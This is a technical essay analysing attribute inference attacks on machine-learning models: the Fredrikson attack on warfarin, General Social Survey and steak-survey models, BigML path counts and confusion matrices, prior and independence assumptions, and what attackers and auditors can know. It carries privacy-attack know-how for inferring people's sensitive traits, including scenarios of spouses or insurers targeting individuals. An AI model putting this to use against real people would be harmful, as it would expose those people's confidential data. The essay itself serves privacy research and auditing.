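The 82.0% for the majority guess, which answers "no" for everybody, is probably a mistake. The white-box attacker made some correct "yes" guesses and no false ones, so his accuracy must be higher than the majority guess's, but the table lists it as only 80.3%. Working backwards from the three other informed methods puts the majority guess at about 80.1%. The black-box attack still falls short of that, but by about a tenth of a point instead of two points.

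The coin toss's 50% precision is also too high. Someone who guesses at random is right about a "yes" only as often as "yes" occurs, so the precision should be about 17% for the steak survey and 20% for the GSS. The black-box attacker's 38.8% precision on the GSS is therefore better than random guessing. Fredrikson and colleagues write that both attacks beat random guessing on precision by at least 30%, but their own table contradicts this for the GSS.

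The paper's introduction also says that the attack would wrongly conclude "almost 60% of the time" that a person had watched such films. That figure is the share of "yes" guesses that were wrong. The attacker wrongly guessed "yes" for about 0.4% of the people who had answered "no".

Recall was low largely because "yes" answers were rare, but also because the other GSS answers are poor predictors of who watches X-rated films. Even the ideal attacker, using a tree built to predict this answer, found only 2.3% of the "yes" answers. His near-perfect result on the steak survey is less informative, because the tree was tested on the same 332 records it was trained on and could have largely memorised them.

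Later studies retested these results. Mehnaz and colleagues developed stronger black-box attacks, while Jayaraman and Evans found that earlier attacks revealed no more than an equally informed attacker could infer without the model.

### How the white-box attack uses path counts

BigML showed anyone with white-box access how many training records had followed each path. These counts were meant to show how much data supported each prediction, but they also contain information about the people in the data.

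Suppose a tree trained on 1,000 respondents has these four paths. The numbers are invented:

| Age | Film answer | Training records |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | Yes | 60 |
| Under 30 | No | 40 |
| 30 or over | Yes | 140 |
| 30 or over | No | 760 |

The marginal prior of "yes" is 20%, and an attacker who has only that figure would apply it to everyone. The path counts show that the share is 60% among people under 30 and about 16% among the rest. These counts are part of the joint distribution, which the Fredrikson attack does not use.

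The counts cover only the combinations of answers that the tree's questions separate, and the training algorithm chose those questions to predict marital happiness. If a path does not include the question about films, its count does not separate "yes" answers from "no" answers.

Let nᵢ be the number of training records on path i and N the total number, so that pᵢ = nᵢ/N is the path's share. The attacker first finds the paths that fit the target's known attributes. He then calculates, for each candidate value v:

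score(v) = P(v) × [Σ pᵢ over paths that fit both v and the known attributes] / [Σ pⱼ over all paths that fit v]

The fraction estimates how likely a person with value v is to follow one of the paths that fit the target. Multiplying it by the prior applies Bayes' rule again, with the path as the evidence. For a respondent under 30 in the example, the score is 0.2 × 0.06/0.20 = 0.06 for "yes" and 0.8 × 0.04/0.80 = 0.04 for "no", so the attacker guesses "yes".

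The paper's formula uses the same notation for both sums. If they covered the same paths, they would cancel, leaving only the prior, and the attacker would never guess "yes" on either survey. So the lower sum presumably covers every path open to v, including those that don't fit the rest of the target record, as in the version above.

On this reading, the estimate is exact in the example because every path includes the film question, but it can be far off when many paths omit it. Suppose the tree puts all 900 people aged 30 or over on a single path. People with either answer can follow that path, so the lower sums become 0.96 for "yes" and 0.94 for "no". The scores for a respondent under 30 are then 0.2 × 0.06/0.96 = 0.013 and 0.8 × 0.04/0.94 = 0.034, and the attacker guesses "no". He would do better to compare the counts directly, 60 "yes" and 40 "no". With the formula, he guesses "yes"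 only if at least 82 of the 100 younger respondents gave that answer. Such a high threshold would produce few "yes" guesses, most of them correct, which matches the results.

The score does not use the true label, so the attacker needs the tree and its counts but does not have to know how happy the respondent's marriage is. The *attribute inference* module of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for testing models, implements this attack with the priors as an input and lists the label as unused. It also offers a variant that first runs the model with each candidate value of the hidden attribute. If exactly one value reproduces the model's prediction for the real record, the attacker picks that value. Otherwise, he goes back to the counts. If the real prediction is unavailable, he can use the true label instead.

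### Few people found, but no false accusations

The white-box attacker was right every time he guessed "yes". In the steak survey he found 12 of the 57 people who said they had cheated. The black-box attacker also found 12, but falsely accused two others. On the GSS the white-box attacker found about 22 of some 3,200 people who had answered "yes", while the black-box attacker found about 32 and made about 50 false accusations. Fredrikson and colleagues attribute the white-box attacker's accuracy to the path counts, which helped him recognise people who had answered "no".

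Perfect precision on so few guesses is limited evidence of how precise the attack is in general. An attacker whose "yes" guesses are right 78% of the time would still get 12 out of 12 about once in twenty tries, and one who is right about 87% of the time would get 22 out of 22 about as often. The results are exact for these two trees, but a similar tree trained on another survey could well produce some false accusations.

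The precision also depends on the targets being in the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 trees for each survey on random halves of the data and attacked both halves. Precision was up to 70 points higher, and recall up to 20 points higher, for people in the training half. For the white-box attack on the steak survey, they describe the improvement in precision as "593×". Taken literally, this would put precision for people outside the training half below 0.2%, far worse than tossing a coin. If they meant 593%, it would be about 14%, close to the 17% of respondents who said they had cheated. The second reading is more plausible, and it would mean that a "yes" guess gave the attacker almost no information about someone outside the training half.

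The attack revealed very little about most of the people surveyed. It guessed "no" for more than 99% of those who had admitted to watching X-rated films. About 20% of the people who received a "no" guess had actually answered "yes", the same share as in the survey as a whole. In the steak survey, the share fell only from 17% overall to 14% among people who received a "no" guess.

The few people the attacker identified completely lost the confidentiality of their answer. The recall of 0.7% is an average over everyone who answered "yes", but the risk was uneven. The attacker got the answer right for about 22 people and learned almost nothing about more than 3,000 others. Respondents could not have known which group they would be in, because that depended on how the tree later divided the data.

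How much low recall protects people depends on what the attacker wants. If he is targeting one particular respondent who answered "yes", he has less than a 1% chance of learning that answer from the GSS tree. If he wants to embarrass or blackmail anyone he can, he may be satisfied with 22 names out of 16,127 records. He would first need the other answers of everyone he tests, and without the true answers, which the researchers had, he could not confirm that all 22 were correct.

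## What goes wrong when attributes are treated as independent

The attackers in the warfarin study knew each patient's race, and some VKORC1 genotypes are far more common in one race than in another. The Fredrikson attack still started from the same genotype frequencies for every patient, because it treated race and genotype as independent.

### What is assumed independent of what

Two attributes are independent if knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. Struppek and colleagues describe the attack as minimising the attacker's errors "assuming all attributes are independent". An attacker who lacks only the sensitive attribute needs just one part of that assumption, namely that the sensitive attribute is independent of all the known ones taken together:

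P(v | known attributes) = P(v)

Ignoring relationships among the known attributes does not harm the attack. For example, older respondents may have spent fewer years in school than younger ones, but the target's age and schooling are the same in every candidate record, so the attacker doesn't need to estimate how often they occur together.

An attacker who lacks other attributes besides the sensitive one must also assume that they are independent of one another, of the sensitive attribute and of everything he knows. To use the error term, he must separately assume that the attributes give no further information about the true label once he has the model's prediction.

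### The same model output, the opposite guess

In the earlier example with labels A and B, 20% of people have the sensitive value "yes". The target's true label is B, and the model predicts B for "yes" and A for "no". The attack guesses "yes". Now suppose that only 10% of the people who share the target's known attributes have that value:

| Prior used for "yes" | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Probability of "yes" | Guess |
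|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, the share among everyone | 0.2 × 0.833 = 0.167 | 0.8 × 0.156 = 0.125 | 57% | Yes |
| 10%, the share among similar people | 0.1 × 0.833 = 0.083 | 0.9 × 0.156 = 0.141 | 37% | No |

The model's outputs and error terms are the same in both rows, so only the prior changes the guess. Jayaraman and Evans recommend the second row's calculation when attributes are correlated. Fredrikson and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that in such cases an attacker may need more background information to guess accurately.

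The attack can also miss a likely "yes". In the earlier invented survey, 20% of all respondents answered "yes", but 60% of those under 30 did. If the model returns the same label for both answers, the attack uses the overall 20% rate and guesses "no", even for respondents under 30.

### Race and genotype in the warfarin data

According to *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions*, a review of warfarin genetics, VKORC1's A variant makes up about 13% of copies of the gene in African-American populations, 40% in white populations and 92% in Asian populations. The last three rows below give the rough genotype shares in each group if a person's two copies are independent draws from that group. The first row gives the shares among the patients in the 2014 study, and the attack uses these as its prior.

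| Group | G/G | A/G | A/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 2014 study (the attack's prior) | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| African-American | 76% | 23% | 2% |
| White | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Asian | 1% | 15% | 85% |

The figures for A/A are close to those in *Optimising Seniors’ Metabolism of Medications and Avoiding Adverse Drug Events*, which gives 82% for people of Chinese or Japanese ancestry and 14% for people of European ancestry. The consortium's patients show a similar pattern. *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) classified 5,542 of them by how sensitive their two genes make them to the drug. About 80% of the Asian patients were sensitive or very sensitive, compared with 5% of the Black patients. Everyone with A/A counts as sensitive, so at most about 80% of these Asian patients had that genotype. Across all 5,542 patients, A/G was the most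 common genotype (37%), followed by G/G (33%) and A/A (30%). In the 2014 study, which used fewer of the consortium's patients, G/G was slightly ahead.

For an Asian patient, the attack gives A/G slightly more weight than A/A before accounting for the dose, although A/A is more than five times as common in the table. The dosing model takes race as an input, but only to predict the dose of a patient whose genotype is already filled in, so it does not show the attacker how common each genotype is among Asian patients.

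### Giving weight to people who cannot exist

When several attributes are unknown, the attack also includes combinations that never occur. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a patient takes insulin and does not know whether the patient has diabetes. In an invented dataset, 20% of patients take insulin, 25% have diabetes, and everyone who takes insulin has diabetes. The target's true label is B, and the error terms are the same as in the previous example.

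| Insulin | Diabetes | Real share | Weight if independent | Model's label | Weight × error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 5% | A | 0.008 |
| Yes | No | 0% | 15% | B | 0.125 |
| No | Yes | 5% | 20% | A | 0.031 |
| No | No | 75% | 60% | A | 0.094 |

The scores are 0.133 for "yes" and 0.125 for "no", so the attacker guesses that the patient takes insulin. Nearly all of the score for "yes" comes from the second row, which describes no real patient. The training data contained no such record, so the model's label for it is an extrapolation. With the real shares, the scores would be 0.031 and 0.125, and the probability of "yes" would be 20% instead of 52%.

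Published tests seldom show how much damage it does to treat attributes as independent. Jin and colleagues note that studies of attribute inference typically assume the attacker knows every attribute except the sensitive one.

### The case for assuming independence anyway

The 2014 paper argues that independence is the least committed assumption for an attacker who knows only the marginal priors. *The Mysterious Optimality of Naive Bayes* supports this by showing that a classifier that assumes independence has the smallest average error if all possible correlations are equally likely.

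The maximum-entropy principle justifies assuming independence only for an attacker who knows the marginal priors but nothing about how the attributes are related. Few real attackers know so little. Anyone can look up how VKORC1 varies with ancestry, and most people know that insulin treats diabetes. Under the principle, the attacker must choose the highest-entropy distribution consistent with everything he knows. Once he adds a known correlation to the marginal priors, the attributes are no longer independent in that distribution.

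Treating attributes as independent can produce a wrong probability but still lead to the right guess. The best-known evidence comes from the naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that attributes are independent within each category and so multiplies the category's prior by the probability of each observed attribute within it. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) compared it with three more elaborate methods on 28 datasets. Its average accuracy was 79.1%, against 76.2% to 77.6% for the others, even though many of the datasets contained strongly related attributes. The average strength of those relationships explained at most 4% of the variation in how far naive Bayes led or trailed the other methods.

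Their explanation is that a classifier only has to rank the right category first. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49% and naive Bayes calculates 99% and 1%, the estimate is badly wrong but the guess is still the best one available.

Domingos and Pazzani illustrate this with two equally common categories, + and −, and three attributes. Attribute A alone gives + a probability of p, attribute C alone gives it a probability of q, and attribute B is an exact copy of A. The best rule ignores B and chooses + when q > 1 − p. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and chooses + when

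q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If p is 0.6, the thresholds are 0.40 and 0.31, so the two rules disagree only when q lies between those values. If every combination of p and q is equally likely, they disagree about 10% of the time.

### When the attack gets away with it

By the same reasoning, the independence assumption changes the guess in the Fredrikson attack only if the marginal prior and the real share in the target's group are on opposite sides of a threshold. In the example with labels A and B, the attacker should guess "yes" if more than 15.8% of people like the target have that value. The marginal prior is 20%, so he guesses "yes". That is the best guess whether the group's real share is 16% or 90%, and it is the wrong choice only for groups below 15.8%. If the model returns the same label for both values, the threshold is 50%, and "no" is the best guess for every group below that.

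A rare value that is concentrated in one group breaks this condition. Suppose only 3% of people have the sensitive value, but 60% of a small group do. The marginal prior is so low that, with this confusion matrix, the attack never guesses "yes". It misses the members of that group, even though an attacker who knew about the concentration could identify them most easily.

The success of naive Bayes is also weaker support for the Fredrikson attack than it seems, because the two methods make different mistakes. Naive Bayes uses the relationship between each known attribute and the one it predicts, but counts overlapping evidence more than once. This often only exaggerates a conclusion that was already correct. To use naive Bayes on the warfarin patients, an attacker would need to know how common each race is among people with each genotype. The Fredrikson attack does not have these figures,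 so it leaves that evidence out and may not do as well.

Naive Bayes also has its own failures. Domingos and Pazzani describe a category that requires at least 8 of 25 yes-or-no attributes to be true. Even after training on every possible record, naive Bayes wrongly accepts records with only 6 or 7 true attributes.

The defence also applies only to the guess. An attacker who wants to find the people most likely to have the sensitive value needs probabilities that rank them correctly. In the example with labels A and B, the attack gives a probability of 20% to everyone for whom both values lead to the same label. Everyone else gets roughly 5%, 56% or 57%, depending on their true label and the model's two predictions. Two people with the same true label and predictions get the same probability, even if the sensitive value is ten times as common among people like the first as among people like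 the second.

### Correcting the prior can make the model less useful

To correct the error, the attacker must replace P(v) with P(v | known attributes), which requires data or published figures about people like the target. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025), a paper on inferring personal attributes from audio, concludes that such attacks need both the marginal prior and the conditional probability, so the attacker has to know the distribution of the data.

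An attacker who knows how the hidden attribute is distributed among people like the target can guess its value without querying the model. If 10% of those people have the value "yes", he will guess "no". If querying the model raises the probability of "yes" to 37%, he will still guess "no". For this reason, *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2021) counts only what an attacker gains beyond his knowledge of the distribution. *SoK* concludes that any better method of filling in missing data is also a better attack.

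How much the model can still add depends on what the attacker knows about the outcome. If he knows how the attributes occur together but not how they relate to the outcome, he can get that relation from the model, and the corrected score combines it with what he already knows. If he knows the full joint distribution, including the outcome, he can calculate P(v | known attributes, y) directly. The model then adds nothing to his knowledge of the population, and can help only if it reveals something about the particular people in its training data.

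In the warfarin study, an attacker who knew only a patient's race might have matched the Fredrikson attack, which used the model, the dose and the rest of the record and reached about 58% accuracy. If he guessed G/G for Black patients, A/G for white patients and A/A for Asian patients, he would be right about 59% of the time. This estimate uses the racial mix that Ma and colleagues report and the genotype shares above, with A/A capped at 80% for Asian patients. It assumes that he does no better than the majority guess for the 8% of patients whose race is mixed or missing. The estimate is rough, because it relies on general population figures and the 2014 study used only some of the consortium's patients.

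The dose does contain further evidence. Ma and colleagues trained a model to predict genetic sensitivity to warfarin from a patient's dose, race, age and other clinical details. Its AUC was 0.87 with the dose and 0.77 without it. An attacker without patient data could exploit that evidence by using a published dosing model, while one with the data could learn the relationship himself.

*Correlation Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye, 2021) presents a partial solution to the dilemma, in which the attacker extracts the missing correlations from the model. He must already know the marginal priors, how strongly each input correlates with the outcome, and how the model's owner trained it. He generates synthetic datasets with different correlations between the inputs and trains a model on each. He then trains a second classifier on the outputs of these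 models to recognise whether two inputs have a negative, low or positive correlation, and applies it to the target model. Finally, he generates synthetic records with the inferred correlations, selects those that resemble the target record, and averages their sensitive values.

Creţu and colleagues tested this on data about football players, with three inputs and one outcome at a time. The attacker had to place the hidden value in the lowest, middle or highest third of its range:

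| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attack with extracted correlations | 49.8% |
| Same method without them | 41.8% |
| Fredrikson attack | 38.4% |
| Random draw from the marginal prior | 35.3% |

The correlations, extracted from the model rather than taken from outside data, added 8 percentage points. They become harder to extract as the number of attributes grows. In tests on synthetic data with logistic regression models, Creţu and colleagues classified the correlation between two inputs correctly 96% of the time with three variables, including the outcome, but only 58% of the time with ten. An attacker without the model was right about 49% of the time.

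## Whether an attacker can obtain the facts the attack needs

Fredrikson and colleagues could find the marginal priors and error statistics on BigML, but Struppek and colleagues doubt that a realistic attacker would have them. What an attacker can find depends on the service, the model and the attacker's relationship to the target. The attacker may not need exact figures, because an error in a prior or a confusion matrix matters only if it changes the guess.

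### Marginal priors

When the sensitive attribute is the only value missing from the record, the attacker needs just one prior, the distribution of that attribute in the training data. Medical papers usually include a table of patient characteristics, statistical offices publish census tables, and some platforms show how often each value occurs in a dataset. Only the platforms' figures are likely to describe exactly the records that trained the model.

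The other figures can describe a different group of people from those in the training data. Mehnaz and colleagues dropped 60% of the General Social Survey respondents because they lacked an answer about X-rated films or the happiness of their marriage. Only married people can answer the second question, so a published figure for all adults who watch X-rated films would not describe the people in the training data. Even the two groups of warfarin patients described earlier, both from the same consortium, differ in their most common VKORC1 genotype.

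In the earlier example with labels A and B, 20% of training records have the sensitive value, and the attacker guesses "yes" if his prior is above 15.8%. Suppose he uses a census figure of 15% instead. The score for "yes" falls to 0.15 × 0.833 = 0.125, the score for "no" rises to 0.85 × 0.156 = 0.133, and he guesses "no". If the target's record is in the training data, this lowers his chance of being right from 57% to 43%. Too high a prior would not have changed his guess.

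The census figure can also be a better choice than the share of training records with the value. If the target is not in the training data and comes from a population in which 15% have the value, the attacker should use 15%.

A small error in the attacker's estimate of how common each value is harms the attack most when two values are almost equally common. Mehnaz and colleagues ran the Fredrikson attack on a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset, an extract of US census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The hidden attribute was marital status, and 47.9% of the 35,222 training members were married. For 25,959 people, the tree predicted the same income bracket whether the attacker filled in "married" or "single". The error term was therefore the same for both values, so the attacker guessed "single", the slightly more common one.

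If he had believed that 51% were married, he would have guessed "married" for all 25,959. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate the effect:

| Prior for "married" | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.9%, the training share | 61.3% | 88.1% | 22.4% |
| 51%, a hypothetical error | 53.5% | 50.9% | 91.1% |

An error of three percentage points would have reversed almost three-quarters of the attacker's guesses. A difference in definitions could easily cause such an error. Mehnaz and colleagues counted separated people as single, but a census table might count them as married.

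### When a correct prior outweighs the model

An attacker with exactly the right prior may still learn nothing from the model. Mehnaz and colleagues retested the attack in its 2015 form on models that they trained with BigML:

| Model | Value sought | People who have it | Guesses of that value | Correct guesses | Accuracy | Majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage survey, decision tree | Watched X-rated films | 3,017 of 15,235 | 640 | 131 | 77.7% | 80.2% |
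| Marriage survey, neural network | Watched X-rated films | 3,017 of 15,235 | 6 | 1 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Adult, decision tree | Married | 16,893 of 35,222 | 4,299 | 3,788 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Adult, neural network | Married | 16,893 of 35,222 | 4,204 | 3,592 | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Steak survey, decision tree | Drinks alcohol | 266 of 331 | 331 | 266 | 80.4% | 80.4% |

The attack did best on marital status, the only attribute here with a nearly balanced prior.

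On the marriage survey's neural network, the attacker guessed "yes" for six people and was right about one. The model gave him some evidence for "yes" on 413 respondents, whose reported happiness it predicted correctly when given "yes" but not when given "no". But only 96 of them, or 23%, had answered "yes", compared with 20% of all respondents. If he had followed this evidence instead of the prior, he would have been wrong about more than three-quarters of the 413.

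The survey's decision tree led to 640 "yes" guesses, of which 20.5% were right, about the same as picking people at random. The tree's confusion matrix on its training data helps to explain this:

| Reported happiness | Predicted "not too happy" | Predicted "pretty happy" | Predicted "very happy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 5 | 63 | 370 | 438 |
| Pretty happy | 0 | 813 | 4,178 | 4,991 |
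| Very happy | 0 | 526 | 9,280 | 9,806 |

Suppose a respondent reported a "pretty happy" marriage, and the tree returns "pretty happy" if the attacker fills in "no" for films and "very happy" if he fills in "yes". The "no" answer produces the label she reported. However, the 2015 error term is the share of her row that received each prediction, 16% for "pretty happy" and 84% for "very happy". The scores are 0.802 × 0.163 = 0.131 for "no" and 0.198 × 0.837 = 0.166 for "yes", so the attacker guesses "yes", even though that answer produces the wrong label.

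The other combinations follow the same pattern. With this matrix and prior, the attacker guesses "yes" exactly when the classifier predicts greater happiness for "yes" than for "no", whatever happiness the respondent reported (the true label).

The 2014 error term avoids this mistake, but it would not have helped the attacker find people who answered "yes". Of the respondents the tree labels "pretty happy", 58% had reported being "pretty happy", as had 30% of those it labels "very happy". The evidence for "yes" can therefore be at most 1.9 times as strong as the evidence for "no", but given the prior, it would have to be more than 4 times as strong for the attacker to guess "yes". He would guess "no" for everyone, except in the rare cases where the tree returns "not too happy". The tree's other predictions could change a guess only if at least 34% of respondents had watched such films.

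Mehnaz and colleagues also criticise the attack for its unstable false positive rate. This rate is the share of people without a value to whom the attacker wrongly assigns it. It was 100% for alcohol, because the attacker classed all 65 non-drinkers as drinkers, and 4.17% for films. Much of this difference depends on which answer counts as positive, because in both tests the attacker mostly guessed the more common answer, which was "yes" for alcohol and "no" for films. If "does not drink" were the positive value, the same alcohol guesses would have a false positive rate of zero.

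Another test by Mehnaz and colleagues is weaker evidence than it appears. The attacker had to place each of the 331 people from the steak survey in one of four age groups. He put them all in the largest group, 30–44, and was right 28.1% of the time. The researchers conclude that the attack had been reduced to guessing the most common group for everyone.

The paper's other figures do not fit the reported accuracy of 28.1%. The tree labelled 319 of the 331 training records correctly, and for 75 people it predicted their actual steak preference under only one age group. With the published matrix, the error term for a correct prediction is at least 17 times the term for a wrong one, whereas the largest age group is only 1.3 times the size of the smallest. The formula should therefore have picked the matching group for all 75 people, and it would have been right about 72 of them. Even if the attacker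 had then put everybody else in the 30–44 group, accuracy would have been 43%. The reported accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the prior outweighed the model.

### The confusion matrix

The matrix that BigML published in 2015 counted training records. Developers more often report results on records they kept out of training, because a model usually scores better on the records it was trained on. In its teaching slides, BigML evaluates a model on the same data used to build it, gets an excellent result, and asks whether the model can be trusted.

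Suppose the developer of the model with labels A and B publishes only this held-out matrix:

| True label | Predicted A | Predicted B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| B | 180 | 220 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The model is right 70% of the time here, compared with 84% on its training data. The target's true label is B, and the model predicts B for "yes" and A for "no". The error terms are now 220/340 = 0.647 for "yes" and 180/660 = 0.273 for "no". Multiplying these by the priors gives scores of 0.129 for "yes" and 0.218 for "no", so the guess changes from "yes" to "no".

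The probability of "yes" under each combination of prior and matrix is as follows:

| Prior for "yes" | Training matrix | Held-out matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the training share | 57%, guess "yes" | 37%, guess "no" |
| 15%, the census share | 48%, guess "no" | 30%, guess "no" |

The confusion matrix from the training data suits an attack on a training member, because it measures the model's errors on the records it was trained on. The held-out matrix is more accurate for someone outside the training data, and an attacker who used the training matrix for such a person would trust the model's output too much. If a developer publishes only held-out results, attackers will tend to underestimate how strong the evidence about training members is.

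Withholding the confusion matrix may not keep it secret. For a model with two labels, anyone can reconstruct it from three figures about the same records: the share with each true label, the share with each predicted label, and the accuracy. In the example's training data, 400 of the 1,000 records have label B, the model predicts B for 360, and 840 predictions are correct. The only matrix that fits these totals has 300 of the 400 B records predicted as B.

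Jayaraman and Evans describe an attacker who builds the matrix himself by querying the model repeatedly. For each query he needs a record with a known true label and a value for every input, including the sensitive attribute. He must therefore already have data on other people that shows how the sensitive attribute relates to the other inputs and the label. With enough of this data, he could predict the attribute without using the model.

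A small sample can also mislead the attacker. If he drew 100 labelled records at random from the training data in the example, his estimate would fall on the wrong side of the threshold about one time in seven, and he would guess "no". With 1,000 records this would almost never happen. But if his records came from outside the training data, he would be estimating the held-out matrix, and more records would only make him more confident in "no".

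### What developers publish now

BigML was still active in 2026, but its documentation describes a more limited service than the one Fredrikson and colleagues attacked. The owner gets a confusion matrix by running a separate evaluation, which BigML computes from a testing dataset. BigML says evaluations stay private unless the owner shares a secret link. A stranger attacking a black-box model can therefore no longer count on finding the confusion matrix for the training data.

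An attacker with white-box access to a BigML decision tree can obtain its training matrix. BigML still displays the tree's path counts, broken down by true label, and the attacker can add up the counts at the ends of the paths. If a path ends in the prediction "unhappy" and contains 22 unhappy and 8 happy respondents, it adds 22 to the cell for unhappy respondents predicted unhappy and 8 to the cell for happy respondents predicted unhappy.

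BigML also provides a summary report for each model, with the true and predicted shares of every label. For a two-label model, the attacker would need only the accuracy on the same records to complete the confusion matrix. The report also ranks the inputs by importance, which could help him choose a model whose predictions depend on the attribute he wants to infer.

Regression models can come with similar information. BigML's *ML Resources*, a guide for programmers, describes a sample linear regression, including counts of the values in an input field and a mean squared error of 342 over 77 records. An attacker can take the square root of that error, about 18.5, as an estimate of σ, the standard deviation required by the regression version of the attack.

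Some model owners also publish the training data. When a user copies a model whose dataset is also in the gallery, BigML offers both together. The attacker can then look for the target's row and may not need the model.

On BigML, a model's owner decides whether to allow white-box access. Owners also have a reason to allow it, because BigML lets them charge for copies. *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?*, by Kabir, Sultana and colleagues, rules out such access because a service has no incentive to publicise a model's parameters. That may be true of the service, but it doesn't apply to an owner who can sell copies.

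Outside such marketplaces, developers often describe their models in model cards, short documents covering a model's purpose, data and performance. The template that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 recommends four error rates for classifiers. Two of them, the false discovery rate and the false omission rate, are the shares of positive and negative predictions, respectively, that are wrong. For a two-label model, an attacker can get the 2014 error term directly from these two rates. The template also includes a description of the training data, or at least of its distribution across relevant groups. A developer who follows it may therefore publish the marginal prior of a sensitive attribute to be transparent about bias.

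Public summaries of medical devices tend to give sensitivity and specificity, the shares of cases with and without the condition that the device labels correctly. An attacker who also knows how common the condition is can calculate the 2014 error term from these figures. The figures normally come from held-out patients, and in draft guidance from January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to keep test data independent of training data. Many of the AI devices the agency has cleared analyse medical images, and Struppek and colleagues point out that attribute inference attacks of this kind work only on tabular data. The summaries are therefore most useful for attacks on devices that take a list of patient characteristics as input.

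### The rest of the record and the true label

The remaining facts are about the target, so the attacker usually needs some connection to the target. A health insurer that pays for warfarin may know the patient's dose, age and medical history, and might have a financial interest in knowing the patient's genetic marker. In the steak survey, a respondent's partner would probably know most of the answers about smoking, gambling and steak, and would have a reason to want the answer about cheating.

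Someone who knows enough about a person to carry out the attack may already know the sensitive attribute. An employer has most of the information in an Adult record, including income, occupation, education and working hours, and often knows from benefits paperwork whether an employee is married. The dataset also contained an attribute with values such as "husband" and "wife", which Mehnaz and colleagues removed because an attacker could have read marital status directly from it.

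A mistake in the background details matters if it changes the model's predictions. In the example with labels A and B, the correct record gives a 57% probability of "yes". If the attacker enters the wrong age and the model predicts B for both values, the probability is 20%, the same as the prior. If the mistake swaps the two predictions, the probability is 4%.

An attacker who does not know a detail about a person must try every value it can take. For a related attack on the Adult tree, Mehnaz and colleagues counted two queries per person when only marital status was missing, 28 when marital status and occupation were missing, 240 when marital status and capital gains were missing, and 3,360 when all three were missing. BigML lets the owner of a black-box model charge for each prediction, so many queries can become expensive, but predictions from a copied white-box model are free.

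The true label is easy to obtain for some models and almost impossible for others. A pharmacist knows a patient's stable warfarin dose exactly. A husband has some idea of how happy his wife is, but may not know whether she answered "pretty happy" or "very happy" on the survey. If a model predicts whether someone will develop a disease within ten years, perhaps nobody knows the true label yet.

An error in the label can do more harm than an error in the prior. Suppose the attacker in the example believes the target's true label is A when it is B. The error terms become 0.167 for "yes" and 0.844 for "no", and the probability of "yes" drops from 57% to 5%. If he is unsure of the label, he can average the two probabilities, weighting each by how likely he thinks its label is. He should then guess "yes" only if he is at least 86% sure that the label is B.

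Recent research still gives the attacker most of this personal knowledge. Kabir and colleagues describe it as standard to assume that the attacker has access to the model, knows all the other attributes and knows the possible values of the hidden one. They do not list the true label separately, although both model-based attacks they describe compare the model's predictions with it.

The possible values of the sensitive attribute are usually the easiest fact to find, because a web form may show them in a menu and a questionnaire lists the permitted answers. The attacker can still get the categories wrong, for example by using "married" and "single" when the model uses seven marital categories. He cannot guess correctly if his list leaves out the target's real value, and if he enters a value outside the model's categories, the prediction may have nothing to do with the target.

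### Models with many attributes

Mehnaz and colleagues say that attribute inference "is not a realistic threat when a dataset has a lot of attributes", because the prediction is then likely to depend very little on any one of them. They therefore tested only datasets with few attributes.

A long record is also harder to complete correctly. Suppose the attacker is right about each attribute 95% of the time, independently of the others. He will have a fully correct record 60% of the time if he needs ten attributes, but only 8% of the time if he needs fifty. Many of his mistakes will not matter, however, if the model barely uses the attributes he gets wrong.

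The number of attributes is only a rough guide to the risk. A model with hundreds of inputs can depend heavily on a few, which could include a genetic marker or a diagnosis. Importance scores are not a reliable guide either. The attack failed on the film answer, which BigML rated at 7.3% of total importance in the marriage tree, but it found 3,788 married people using the Adult tree, where marital status was rated at 9.6%.

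Measuring how often the prediction changes with the sensitive attribute is more informative. Changing marital status altered the Adult tree's prediction for 26% of people. In the marriage survey, exactly one of the two answers to the film question made the model predict the happiness the person had reported for 16% of people with the decision tree and 7% with the neural network. An auditor can run this check on real records, however many attributes there are.

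### How much knowledge an audit should assume

Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so European data protection law does not require an auditor to assume that the attacker knows everything. Those means depend on what other information a person may have, how much time and money it would take to get more, and what technology is available now or may become available. The developer should also consider people who were not meant to have access to the model.

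By this standard, an attacker can plainly obtain a prior from a published table or a matrix that he can reconstruct from published totals. A stranger may be unable to assemble a full survey record at reasonable cost, but a spouse could already know nearly all of it, and an assessment that considers only strangers would miss this. The opinion's test for anonymity concerns people whose data trained the model, so a model could pass it and still help an attacker make inferences about other people.

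There is a good case for assuming that the attacker knows more than he probably does. A developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and someone may publish the missing statistics later. An approximate figure is often enough. In the example with the training matrix, any prior between 16.5% and 50% gives the same guesses as the correct 20%. Later attacks need neither the priors nor the matrix, so a model protected only by their secrecy may not stay safe for long. An attacker with a bad prior can also still act on a wrong guess and falsely accuse the target.

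But an audit that assumes a very well-informed attacker can underestimate how much the model gives away. Jayaraman and Evans tested this with Texas hospital records, using attackers who held different amounts of data from the same population. Each attacker picked the 100 patients he considered most likely to be Hispanic, once with imputation alone and once with a black-box attack on a model. The table shows what share of those patients really were Hispanic:

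| Records the attacker holds | Imputation, without the model | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% |

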